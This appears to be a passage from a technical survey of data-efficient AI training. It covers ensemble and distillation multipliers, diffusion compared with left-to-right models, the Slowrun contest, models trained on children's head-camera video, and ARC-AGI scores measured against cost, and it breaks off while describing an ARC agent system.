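The figure of 3.75 is safer than the 5.17 in the abstract because it comes from models that exist, while 5.17 comes from a curve fitted to the limits of other curves.

Either way, the multiplier looks large next to the change in loss, because loss falls slowly as data grow. In the fitted curves, the part of the loss above a floor of about 1.9 is inversely proportional to the number of tokens raised to a power between 0.23 and 0.24. Five times as much data therefore removes just under a third of that part, and any method that removes as much counts as a fivefold saving in data.

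The improvement carried over to tests the team hadn't looked at until the end. Their best ensemble did about 9% better than the best standard model on average across three sets of multiple-choice questions, called PIQA, SciQ and ARC-Easy. (ARC-Easy contains school science questions and has nothing to do with ARC-AGI.)

The paper's largest multiplier, 17.5, is less convincing. For that experiment, the team continued training Llama 3.2 3B, an already pretrained Meta model, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion scored 39.2%. But the team had also reduced the batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates, and that change alone raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 34.5%. The 73-billion-token model kept the original settings, so part of the 17.5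 comes from better tuning.

### Putting the ensemble into one model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one. Kim and colleagues reduced this by distillation, which trains a small "student" on the output of a larger "teacher". They had eight 300-million-parameter models write text, mixed nine parts of it with one part real text, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for a single model with strong weight decay, so the student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the single model.

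More surprisingly, a single model can also be a useful teacher. A model with a loss of 3.71 generated text, and a new model of the same size trained on a mix of that text and the real text reached a loss of about 3.44. The teacher had seen only the same 200 million tokens, so its text added no new information about language. The real text was still essential, since a student trained only on the teacher's text reached 4.07. One theoretical account treats the student as in effect an ensemble of two models, because it combines what the teacher learned with what the student learns from its own random starting point.

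### Diffusion models, and a simpler explanation

Masked diffusion, the design behind a 2025 BabyLM winner, seemed for a few months to be a more fundamental improvement. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary left-to-right models on 25 to 100 million tokens. At 100 million tokens, the best left-to-right model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and showed no sign of overfitting. They estimated that repeated text is nearly as good as new text for about 100 passes with diffusion, compared with four for left-to-right training.

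Diffusion models need far more computation, though. Earlier studies found that they needed up to 16 times as much to match left-to-right models when both read their text only once. In the team's fitted formula, the computation diffusion needs to overtake left-to-right models is proportional to the amount of text to the power 2.174, so ten times as much text means about 150 times as much computation.

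Prabhudesai and colleagues attributed diffusion's advantage to word order. A left-to-right model has the same prediction task each time a sentence is repeated, while a diffusion model has to fill in different blanks. To test this explanation, they trained left-to-right models on text in shuffled orders as well as the normal one. With 16 orders, their loss came close to that of diffusion models.

That experiment doesn't show that diffusion itself is needed. The comparison also had a weakness, because all the models used a weight decay of 0.1, which Kim's group soon afterwards found far too low for left-to-right models trained on repeated text.

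Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, tested the simpler explanation. They trained models of about 600 million parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens, and averaged their scores on six language tests:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary left-to-right | 46.8% |
| Left-to-right, with words hidden at random in the input | 48.0% |
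| Full diffusion | 48.1% |
| Left-to-right, weight decay raised to 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Left-to-right, with 10% dropout | 51.3% |

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's internal signals during training, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. The team applied it to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Hiding input words at random accounted for almost all of diffusion's gain, and ordinary dropout gave a gain more than three times as large.

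Unlike Gao and colleagues, Prabhudesai's group had found that hiding words from left-to-right models didn't help, perhaps because they hid the words differently and trained for only 50 passes. Gao and colleagues report no results for a diffusion model with the extra dropout or weight decay, so a well-regularized diffusion model might still outperform a well-regularized left-to-right one. But the original result is no longer good evidence for a different way of learning, because a standard technique produces a larger gain.

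Gao's team also reports that its diffusion model beat Qwen3-0.6B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Taken literally, that is a multiplier of at least 12,000. But a network as small as Qwen3-0.6B probably can't make use of most of those tokens, so the comparison has the same defect as the one between ELC-BERT and Llama 2.

### The Slowrun contest

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned the experiment into an open contest. Everyone trains on the same 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. The name is a joke about "speedruns", contests to train a small model as fast as possible. Slowrun has four tracks, with time limits for a machine with eight H100s, a type of Nvidia processor:

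| Track | Limit | First entry's loss | Best loss by early May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 15 minutes | 3.428 | 3.332 |
| Limited | 1 hour | 3.402 | 3.195 |
| Two-hour | 2 hours | 3.203 | 3.144 |
| Unlimited | in practice, 64 H100s for a week | 3.402 | 3.001 |

The unlimited track shows what extra computation achieves. Its first entry took 47 minutes on eight processors and cost about $12. The entry that reached 3.001 in April took 68 hours on 32 processors, which is nearly 350 times as much processor time and would cost about $4,000 at the same price. It used an ensemble and many smaller refinements. The one-hour track achieved about half of that improvement with 25% more running time than its first entry, through changes such as reshuffling the text for every pass and averaging the weights from different points in training.

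The lowest loss published by June 2026 was 2.987, in *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Q Labs staff. They used a few long runs and saved many models from each, because training every member of an ensemble from scratch is wasteful. Every two passes, the learning rate rose to push the model away from its current solution, then fell to let it settle into a new one, which they saved. After a warm-up, they also trained each model to match the predictions of the one saved before it. Finally, they fitted a weight for each saved model on held-out text. With 56 passes, this method matched an ordinary ensemble that had used 256.

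The record took 960 passes, almost four times as many as the 256 that had already reached 3.003, and improved on that result by only 0.016. By the 6-FLOP rule from the previous section, 960 passes with a model of 1.8 billion parameters take about 10²¹ FLOP, or 10¹³ for each token in the corpus. That is more per token than in the frontier training run estimated earlier, but only about a three-hundredth of the computation a child's brain has available per word. Slowrun has thus begun to test how far extra computation can replace extra text, which BabyLM can't test, and the returns from this method are already shrinking.

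Mandal and colleagues put the record's multiplier at 12.9. In March, Q Labs had announced a multiplier of 10 for an ensemble totaling 18 billion parameters. These figures aren't comparable with Kim's 5.17 because they use a different reference. Kim's reference is the standard recipe, which already repeats its text for a well-chosen number of passes, while Slowrun's is Nanochat, a simple training program that Q Labs describes as a one-pass baseline. Mandal's reference ensemble, which uses none of the paper's new ideas, already has a multiplier of about 10.

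Multipliers based on test scores are even less reliable. On PIQA, the 960-pass version scored half a point lower than the 256-pass version, well within the margin of error, yet this difference lowered the multiplier from 17.0 to 14.7.

### Using the same layers again

In an ordinary transformer, more computation per token usually means more parameters, which increase overfitting when there is little text. Recursive transformers can add computation without adding many parameters. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* describes a model that applies a single block of layers 16 or 24 times, each time to the output of the previous round. Almost all the weights are the same in every round. The model also compresses its stored vocabulary, because the vocabulary can take up most of the parameters in a very small model.

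When trained on 10 million words, the recursive model averaged 45.8% on three tests, compared with 45.1% for the best standard model. When trained on 100 million words, a recursive model with 404 million parameters got 63.9%, compared with 63.5% for a standard model with 1.22 billion. It also beat the left-to-right version of GPT-BERT, BabyLM's long-standing baseline, by 1.6 points on a set of five tests. The recursive model trained on 10 million words trailed GPT-BERT by 2.3 points, mostly because of a poor score on entity tracking.

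These are small gains for a lot of computation. The larger model's shared block holds about 236 million parameters and processes each token 24 times, so training it takes roughly five times as much computation as training the standard model. The researchers say that compute efficiency isn't their goal. They show that how the extra computation is used matters, since standard models given the same amount through additional passes got worse. More rounds don't always help either. In a test at the 10-million-word scale, scores rose up to 16 rounds and then slipped.

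Several Slowrun records also run a group of middle layers more than once, and Together AI's *Parcae* (2026) reports a looped model as good as a transformer twice its size. The smaller model saves memory, which is useful on a phone, but looping does not by itself save computation. A later section covers small recursive networks, which have also done well on puzzles.

### Less data, more computation

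An example based on the sizes in Kim's paper shows how the two kinds of efficiency can move in opposite directions. Suppose a standard model with 600 million parameters reaches some loss after four passes over 1 billion tokens. An ensemble of ten models, with 1.4 billion parameters each, reaches the same loss after 16 passes over 200 million tokens. The data-efficiency multiplier is 5. The training costs are:

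standard model: 6 × (6 × 10⁸ parameters) × (4 × 10⁹ tokens) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

ensemble: 10 × 6 × (1.4 × 10⁹ parameters) × (3.2 × 10⁹ tokens) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The ensemble needs a fifth of the text but about 19 times the computation to train. It also takes 23 times as much computation to run, because every token passes through 14 billion parameters instead of 600 million. Distillation could remove most of the computation needed to run it, but would add to the computation needed for training.

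The figure of ten members is invented and probably too low, because Kim's 5.17 is for an infinite ensemble of infinitely large models, which would need infinite computation. For the ensemble of five that the team did train, the same assumptions give about 12 times the computation for 3.75 times less data. Neither compute estimate includes the many trial runs needed to find good settings.

For a large developer that has run out of text, this could be a good trade. If computation quadruples every year, a 19-fold increase takes about two years, while web text growing at 3% a year would take more than 50 years to grow fivefold. A small group with few processors would be worse off, unless it was short of data in a specialised field. If the factor of 19 held for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the data-efficient version would use almost 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice as much as GPT-6 Astra. Such a run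 would be easier for regulators and rivals to notice.

Anyone claiming a compute-efficient paradigm therefore needs to report the total FLOP used to reach a given score, including the FLOP for every ensemble member and teacher. A data multiplier is not a substitute for that total. Engineering can reduce the extra compute, as Mandal's team did when it cut 256 passes to 56, but that saving is relative to another very compute-intensive method.

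### Familiar parts

Nearly every technique that worked in these experiments is old. Kim and colleagues note that their techniques resemble what researchers used before large language models, when datasets were small. Transformers that reuse their layers date from 2019 at the latest. Mandal's team justifies its method by Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal in which a predictor averages over every computable explanation of the data and gives simpler ones more weight. The team built an efficient ensemble with distillation, and other researchers had already used both.

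The shape of the curves is more informative than the age of the parts, since old parts could still add up to something important. Kim's three recipes improve with data at almost the same rate and approach almost the same floor, so the fitted curves predict a roughly constant multiplier as the amount of text grows. This is usual when a method wastes less of its data but learns in the same way. The multiplier would grow with the amount of data if a learner got more from each new sentence the more it already knew, as children seem to when learning words, but none of these experiments has found such growth.

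The gains are also small compared with the gap in data efficiency between models and people. If the Slowrun multiplier of 12.9 applied in full to a leading model, its estimated 20 trillion words of training text would fall to about 1.5 trillion, still 15,000 times BabyLM's allowance.

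## Models trained on video from children's head cameras

The comparisons so far count only words, but children also see and handle the things people talk about, and people answer them when they speak. Frank (2023) lists three possible reasons why children need so much less language than models: the concepts they already have, the link between words and what they perceive, and the social nature of the speech they hear. If the link to perception matters a lot, a budget of 100 million words understates a child's training data.

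### Counting bytes

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that a young child has taken in at least as much data as the largest language models. In one version, which Le (2025) copied into a blog post called *Model Distillation*, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and each of 2 million optic nerve fibres carries 10 bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × (2 × 10⁶ fibres) × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

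A model trained on 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, gets 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child gets more than 50 times as much data. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, quotes another version of the comparison, in which the optic nerve carries only about 1 megabyte a second. The child's vision and a big model's text then both come to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. Other estimates of the optic nerve's data rate start at 1 megabit a second, which would give the child about 7 × 10¹² bytes, well below the model's total.

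The usual reply is that most of these bytes are redundant. At the lower of LeCun's two rates, a child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 60 megabytes and learns almost nothing. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) measured this redundancy in internet video in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. Once their model had one frame, showing it a tenth of a slightly later frame removed 90% of its error in predicting the rest of that later frame.

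Like video, text is redundant, as *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) points out. That blog post estimates that all the senses together deliver only 474 kilobits a second, but still concludes that a three-year-old has probably had as much data as Meta's Llama 65B. LeCun argues that redundancy helps, because a learner can practise predicting a hidden part of a scene only if the visible parts contain clues to it.

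Counting bytes won't settle this, because it doesn't measure how much the data helps with learning any particular skill. Watching a ball roll, for example, can teach a child how balls move, but probably not how to use auxiliary verbs. A more direct test is to record what a child sees and hears and train a model on the recordings.

### One child's 61 hours

SAYCam was the first large set of such recordings. It contains about 500 hours of video from three children, who wore head cameras for one or two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. According to *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), 221 of the hours come from a child known as S, 141 from A and 137 from Y.

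*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of video from S, about 1% of the child's waking time over the period. The recordings yielded 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, which total 225,000 words and word-like units. The model, CVCL, has one network that turns a frame into a list of numbers and another that does the same for an utterance. The vision network was pretrained without labels on this child's video alone.

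CVCL learns by contrastive training. For each frame, it computes a similarity *s* to every utterance in a batch and turns these into probabilities:

probability of utterance 1 = exp(*s*₁ ÷ τ) ÷ [exp(*s*₁ ÷ τ) + exp(*s*₂ ÷ τ) + …]

Training raises the probability of the utterance that accompanied each frame, and of the frame that accompanied each utterance. The constant τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. At a typical setting of 0.07, if the right utterance has a similarity of 0.5 and three others have 0.3, the right one gets a probability of 85%. The model has to work out which object a word names without being told, from which words and sights tend to occur together.

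For the test, the model received a word and four images and had to choose the matching image, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | 22 words, frames from the child's own videos | 64 words, new photographs of single objects |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CVCL, frames and utterances re-paired at random | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CVCL with an untrained vision network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% | 99.4% |

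The second row shows that CVCL learned from words and sights occurring together. The near-tie with CLIP in the first column is weak evidence that CVCL matches CLIP, because CVCL was working with one child's familiar rooms and toys, and even CLIP did badly on ambiguous categories such as "floor" and "hand". On new photographs, CVCL scored about 10 points above chance, while CLIP was nearly perfect.

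It's also unclear how much of what CVCL learned was word meaning. The adults around S mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, and the model linked the word to sand. A model can match words to many familiar frames correctly just by learning the settings in which the words are used. CVCL also had help that children don't get, since its transcripts marked where each word began and ended and it went through the recordings repeatedly. But it had only still frames, which must make verbs hard to learn, and it couldn't reach for objects or ask questions.

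Vong and colleagues took the test frames from the same videos as the training data, so the model might have just memorised those scenes. Vong and Lake (2025) tested this in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*. A model trained on different videos from S scored 57.1%, almost the same as the score of a model trained on the original videos with automatic transcripts. They also trained a separate model for each SAYCam child and tested it on 41 words. The best scores were 51% for S, 49% for Y and 43% for A, whose parents often talked to each other about things out of view.

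### More children and more hours

BabyView is the larger successor to SAYCam. Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The BabyView dataset* with 493 hours of high-resolution video, and by 2026 it had 2,701 hours from 51 children.

In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on an 863-hour version. They used a contrastive design and a generative one that learns to write captions. In their test, a model chooses between two options on questions about nouns, adjectives and grammar, all using words from its own training data. The generative model scored 50.5%, where guessing would score 50%. The contrastive model did slightly better, and the team also trained it on other datasets of roughly similar size:

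| Training data | Contrastive model's score |
|---|---|
| BabyView | 53.6% |
| Adults' head cameras | 50.8% |
| Instructional videos | 56.1% |
| Captioned photographs | 66.5% |
| The same, with half the captions re-paired at random | 64.6% |
| The same, with three-quarters re-paired | 61.2% |
| The same, with all re-paired | 48.8% |

Models trained on web-scale data scored between 79% and 93%. Lin and colleagues blame the weak match between what people say around a child and what the camera records. The re-pairing experiment supports this explanation, although performance held up surprisingly well until almost all the captions were wrong.

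The team has turned this into an open challenge in which entrants may train only on those 863 hours and may not use pretrained components. If an entry closed much of the gap to web-scale models, that would be evidence that the main obstacle is the learning method rather than the amount of data.

*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) separated learning to see from learning names. It used 2,441 hours of mostly English recordings from 48 children, which gave 1.69 million pairs of frames and utterances. At about five words per utterance, the pairs contain roughly 8 million words, slightly below BabyLM's smaller word limit. The models learned words only from these pairs, using a fixed vision network. One set of vision networks had trained on 1.7 billion internet images and another only on BabyView's 9.7 million frames.

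On 60 of the photographed objects, the best model with internet-trained vision scored 81.6%. Models with child-trained vision scored above chance but far lower at every amount of data. Their vision networks could tell the clean test photographs apart almost perfectly, so the models seem to have trouble picking objects out of cluttered home video. Because the 81.6% model's vision was trained on internet data, its score is not a human-scale result, just as a BabyLM entry trained on GPT-4's stories is not. Both kinds of model "learned words from children's video", so a headline saying only that doesn't show whether the result is human-scale.

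Frank and colleagues also asked Gemini, a Google model, which utterances referred to something visible. It picked out 10% of them, though human checks suggest the true figure is about 16%. When they trained the best model on only those utterances, paired with their video, it scored 88.8%, better than with ten times as much unfiltered data. Training on everything except those pairs sharply reduced accuracy. The apparent tenfold gain in data efficiency relied on a web-trained model to select the pairs. Children have to find the useful moments themselves, probably with help from a speaker's gaze and pointing.

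This is one of the few experiments that compare models with children on the same words. The team estimated children's scores from parents' reports of which words they knew, and converted recorded hours to age at 4,000 waking hours a year. By that count, a one-year-old has had more hours of experience than the whole dataset contains, but knows few of the test words. Children's knowledge then grows quickly during the second year, and their curve is much steeper than the models' curves. On a harder vocabulary test designed for ages 5 to 12, the best model scored 48%, compared with 25% for guessing.

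### Whether images help with language

So far, adding images has mostly not made small language models better at language, which is some evidence that sight doesn't explain much of children's efficiency with words. Lin and colleagues tested their text networks before and after training them together with images. On BabyView, the contrastive model's text network fell from 72.4% to 71.4% on language tests, and the generative model's fell from 58.8% to 54.6%.

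Results on BabyLM's image track were also discouraging. Its training data had 2.9 million images and 100 million words, half plain text and half captions. The organisers' baselines were two existing designs, GIT and Flamingo, each with a fixed, pretrained image network. None of the three entries in 2024 beat them, so Charpentier and colleagues used them again in 2025. Their list of tracks where a 2025 entry beat the baselines doesn't include the image track.

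Captions describe their images, so a poor match between words and pictures can't be the main reason here. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the design of the track may have made the models hard to train. Captioned photographs also lack most of what a child gets from a scene, such as movement and the chance to act. These results are evidence against the idea that adding pictures to a standard model is enough, but they show little about what a better method could do with the same input.

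### Predicting the next moment

The best results from children's video come from a model that doesn't use words. Aw and colleagues at Stanford trained their Zero-shot World Model on 868 hours of BabyView, about three months of waking life. The model receives one complete frame and a random 10% of the small square patches in another frame, 150 to 450 milliseconds away, and has to fill in the rest. The complete frame shows what everything looks like, so the patches from the other frame mainly add information about how things have moved.

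After training, the researchers can get answers from the model without labelled examples by changing its input slightly and comparing the predictions. To find an object, they shift one patch of it and see which other pixels the model predicts will move with it. To judge depth, they track how points shift between a left-eye and a right-eye view, since near things shift more.

The model trained on BabyView was competitive with specialised, label-trained systems at tracking points in real videos. It correctly judged which of two points was farther away more than 90% of the time. It outlined objects about as well as some label-trained systems, though not as well as Meta's SAM 2. On a new test of simple physics, such as what happens to a stacked object when a hand moves the one beneath it, the model scored close to 100% in almost every category.

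The same design did only somewhat better when trained on about 7,000 hours of more varied video, much of it from the internet. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child, roughly two weeks of waking life, did about as well as the one trained on all 868 hours, even when training went through the recordings only once, in order of the child's age. V-JEPA 2 is one of a family of models, favoured by LeCun, that predict an abstract description of a scene instead of its pixels, as The Next Web explains in *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. Its standard version also did very well on the physics test, but a version trained on BabyView did not.

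This is a real advance in learning from a child's visual experience, and it depends on the method. When Aw and colleagues hid equal shares of both frames, performance was much worse. But the flat response to more data has two possible explanations. The model may be extremely data-efficient, or these tasks may need so little data that they can't reveal large differences, as with BLiMP and common grammar. The researchers also wrote the procedure for each task themselves, so some of the competence comes from them. (They suggest that evolution might supply children with something similar.)

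The study tested no children and used the label-trained systems as a stand-in for human performance, because people would presumably score near the maximum. The model can't name anything, and its predictions blur when the future is uncertain. It works with two frames at a time, so the tests don't cover whether it can represent a hidden object as still existing.

### How many hours would reach human level

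More recordings usually help, but how much they help varies widely. When Vong and Lake used about 3.5 times as much video of S as the original experiment, accuracy on the 22 familiar words rose only to 63.2%. The new recordings mostly showed the same kinds of scene, and CLIP's 66.7% suggests there was little room to improve on that test. In Frank and colleagues' experiment, the models with internet-trained vision kept improving on new photographs as they were given more data. The number of children made no meaningful difference when the amount of video was the same.

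The most specific forecast is in Orhan (2023), *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*. Orhan trained 78 models on up to 4,971 hours of video, three-quarters of it from adults' head cameras and a tenth from SAYCam. Orhan then gave the models a little training on labelled images and tested them on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's top five guesses. Orhan took 90% as the lower bound for human accuracy. The best model scored 71.4% after training on 2% of ImageNet's labelled images.

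Orhan then fitted a formula to the results:

accuracy = (*a*₁ log hours + *b*₁) × (*a*₂ log parameters + *b*₂) × (*a*₃ log resolution + *b*₃)

The terms multiply, so each extra hour of video raises the score more when the model is larger and the images are sharper. Quadrupling all three, to 20,000 hours, 2.5 billion parameters and images 952 pixels across, gives a predicted score of 93.6%. With half as many labelled images, the predicted score is 83.5%, which is below the human range. The same data imply that reaching human level with a small model and small images would take between 1 million and 100 million years of video.

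Orhan converts 20,000 hours to 2.3 years by counting all 24 hours of each day. At 4,000 waking hours a year, it is five years. On a harder test with distorted and unusual images, the forecast for roughly human accuracy is 14.2 years of continuous video, or 31 years of waking life. That is too much to support the claim that the models would need no more experience than people do.

Forecasts from small amounts of video can also be too pessimistic. An earlier team used about 200 hours of S's recordings to estimate how well video models would learn to recognise actions with more video. The models in *HVM-1* (2024), trained on nearly 5,000 hours of humanlike video, did significantly better than that trend predicted. The paper suggests that the greater variety of people and places may have helped, so the extra hours may not fully explain the improvement.

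The whole BabyView dataset covers about eight months of waking life, pooled from 51 children, so any estimate for a two-year-old's experience is still an extrapolation. The shape of the learning curve may matter more than the number of hours. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* compared children with models trained on text, which left open whether seeing the world causes the acceleration. Frank and colleagues' models learned words together with images and still didn't accelerate. The team's suggested explanations for children's acceleration include their maturing memory and attention, and their growing ability to work out what a speaker means.

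## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: scoring accuracy against cost

The experiments with children's words and video limit what a model learns from. ARC-AGI places no limit on training. It tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, and how much the attempt costs. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first set of puzzles in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs yearly contests based on them. ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, use the same kind of puzzle. (ARC-AGI-3 consists of games and has its own section.)

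### An ARC puzzle

Each puzzle has two or more demonstrations, usually three. A demonstration is a pair of coloured grids, an input and the output that some hidden rule produces from it. The test-taker gets a new input grid and has to produce its output. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 squares, with ten possible colours, and language models usually receive them as numbers. In this made-up example, 0 is an empty square and the other numbers are colours:

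```
Demonstration 1         Demonstration 2         Test
input      output       input      output       input      output
2 2 0 0    2 2 0 0      0 2 0 0    0 0 0 0      3 0 0 0    ? ? ? ?
2 0 0 0    2 0 0 0      0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0      0 0 4 4    ? ? ? ?
0 0 0 1    0 0 0 0      0 0 1 1    0 0 1 1      0 0 0 4    ? ? ? ?
0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0      0 0 1 1    0 0 1 1      0 0 0 0    ? ? ? ?
```

The first demonstration fits at least two rules: keep colour 2, or keep the larger shape. The second erases colour 2, so the rule must be about size. The answer keeps the three 4s and erases the 3. Test-takers get two attempts at each test grid, and every square has to be right.

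The puzzles require no language and no facts about the world. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), they assume only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as the idea of an object and simple arithmetic, which children typically have before they turn four. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public, which is the basis for the human score of 100% often shown beside AI results. But the average person scores 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

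### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In the 2019 paper that introduced the puzzles, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Chollet's full formula averages over many tasks and ways of training. For a single task it comes down to roughly this:

efficiency = (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

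Chollet measures the last three terms against the shortest program that would solve the task. Priors are the share of that program the system has before it starts. Experience is the share it picks up from practice. Generalisation difficulty is the share that even an ideal learner couldn't get from the practice examples, because the test situations differ from them.

Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.6. The first started with 0.1 of the solution and gained 0.2 from practice, so its efficiency is (1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second started with 0.5 of the solution and gained 0.1 from practice, so its efficiency is (1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 + 0.1) = 1. Both would get the same score on an ordinary test, but by Chollet's definition the first is twice as intelligent.

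Nobody can calculate these shares for a real system, since no general method finds the shortest program for a task. ARC is designed to hold them roughly constant. Every puzzle has a new rule, which keeps the difficulty high, and the small number of demonstrations limits experience. The puzzles require only Core Knowledge, so extra priors shouldn't help much. If these controls worked, skill alone would be a fair measure of efficiency.

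It holds better for people than for AI systems. The benchmark measures a system's skill and fixes how many demonstrations it gets for each puzzle, but it doesn't measure what the system learned beforehand. A developer can train a model on trillions of words and any number of practice puzzles. That training would increase the denominator in Chollet's formula, as priors or as experience depending on when one starts counting.

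*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises two further objections. The first is that Chollet's list of Core Knowledge seems incomplete, because several puzzles need logical operations, such as AND and OR, that aren't on the list. The second is that each puzzle has a single correct answer and comes with all the information needed to find it, so a system never has to explore. Chollet himself has written that ARC-AGI "is not an acid test for AGI".

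### Two controls on cost

Cost per task is the money spent on computation to attempt one puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots it against accuracy, on the principle that an intelligent system should reach correct answers using few resources. Commercial models are eligible, but ARC Prize excludes any system that cost $10,000 or more to run.

Developers can raise their scores by spending more on each puzzle, and plotting accuracy against cost makes this visible. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version built to reason for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle. The company Poetiq added software that made Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers, which raised its accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle.

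The contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, gives every entry the same computing budget and ranks entries only by accuracy. Teams submit a program that runs without internet access, so it can't call a commercial model, and they must publish their code to win a prize. In 2025, each program ran on four Nvidia L4s, a modest type of processor, and ARC Prize valued the computing time at about $50.

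The two controls also use different puzzles. The public leaderboard uses 120 "semi-private" puzzles, which the foundation has never published but has sent to commercial models for testing, so some may have leaked. The contest's prizes are based on another 120 puzzles, which are fully private. Teams see their semi-private scores during the contest and can adjust their systems in response, but they get a private score only once, after the contest closes. The private score is therefore more trustworthy.

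The 2025 contest winner's reported cost of $0.20 a puzzle is probably the value of the whole hardware allowance divided by the number of puzzles, not a measurement of what that system used. The allowance is worth $50, and contest programs have to get through both sets, 240 puzzles in all, which works out to $0.21 a puzzle. Any entry that used its full time would cost the same.

Both controls are only rough measures of how efficiently a system uses compute when it runs, and neither includes the cost of training. A commercial price includes the seller's profit, and it can fall because chips got cheaper, even if the method stays the same.

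### From o3 to the 2026 contest

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before answering, was the first system to do well on ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024 a preview version scored 75.7% at a cost the foundation first estimated at about $20 a puzzle. It scored 87.5% using 172 times as much computation, which would cost more than $3,000 a puzzle at the same rate. The foundation later raised its estimates. OpenAI had included public ARC puzzles in o3's training data.

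AI systems scored far lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the new version, reports May 2025 results for the version of o3 that OpenAI had released by then. At its medium setting, o3 scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, where the paper treats anything below 5% as noise. The score of the 2024 contest winner fell from 56.0% to 2.5%. People found the second version harder too, but their average fell by only 16 points. What these systems had learned from the first set evidently didn't carry over to longer combinations of the same basic ideas.

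They caught up within two years:

| Date | System | Puzzles | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | private | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | semi-private | 54% | about $30 |
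| December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | private | 91.25% | about $0.20, if the hardware is still worth $50 |

NVARC was a two-person team from Nvidia, which describes the entry as a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. The team generated large numbers of artificial puzzles to train it on. The system also used test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on a puzzle's own demonstrations just before it answers. The runner-up scored 16.5% with a masked diffusion model, the same design that won a BabyLM prize that year.

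The 2026 results came out on December 4. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed the foundation's grand prize target of 85% on the private puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, well above the 60% that an average person scores, and Tufa Labs came second. ARC-AGI-2 no longer separates the best systems, and the foundation had already decided to drop it from the contest after 2026.

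Taken at face value, the table shows that accuracy nearly quadrupled in a year at a fixed cost, and that the cost of scoring above 54% fell by a factor of about 150. The second comparison is rough because it compares a commercial price with the value of some hardware, and the two scores come from different puzzles. Still, accounting errors are unlikely to explain a drop that large.

### A large model on four small processors

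News reports of Chen's win give few details of how the system works. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another top-ranked entry more fully. That entry scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, using four L4s for twelve hours. The leaderboard uses the semi-private puzzles, so this score isn't directly comparable with Chen's. Each set has 120 puzzles, so scores at this level have a standard error of about 3 points from chance alone, and the difference between the two scores would be weak evidence even if the puzzles were the same.

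Frieder's system starts from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a pretrained language model with 176 billion parameters and openly available weights. Several copies work as agents on the same puzzle, each in its own workspace. Each agent writes and tests a program meant to turn input grids into output grids, rather than drawing the answer directly.

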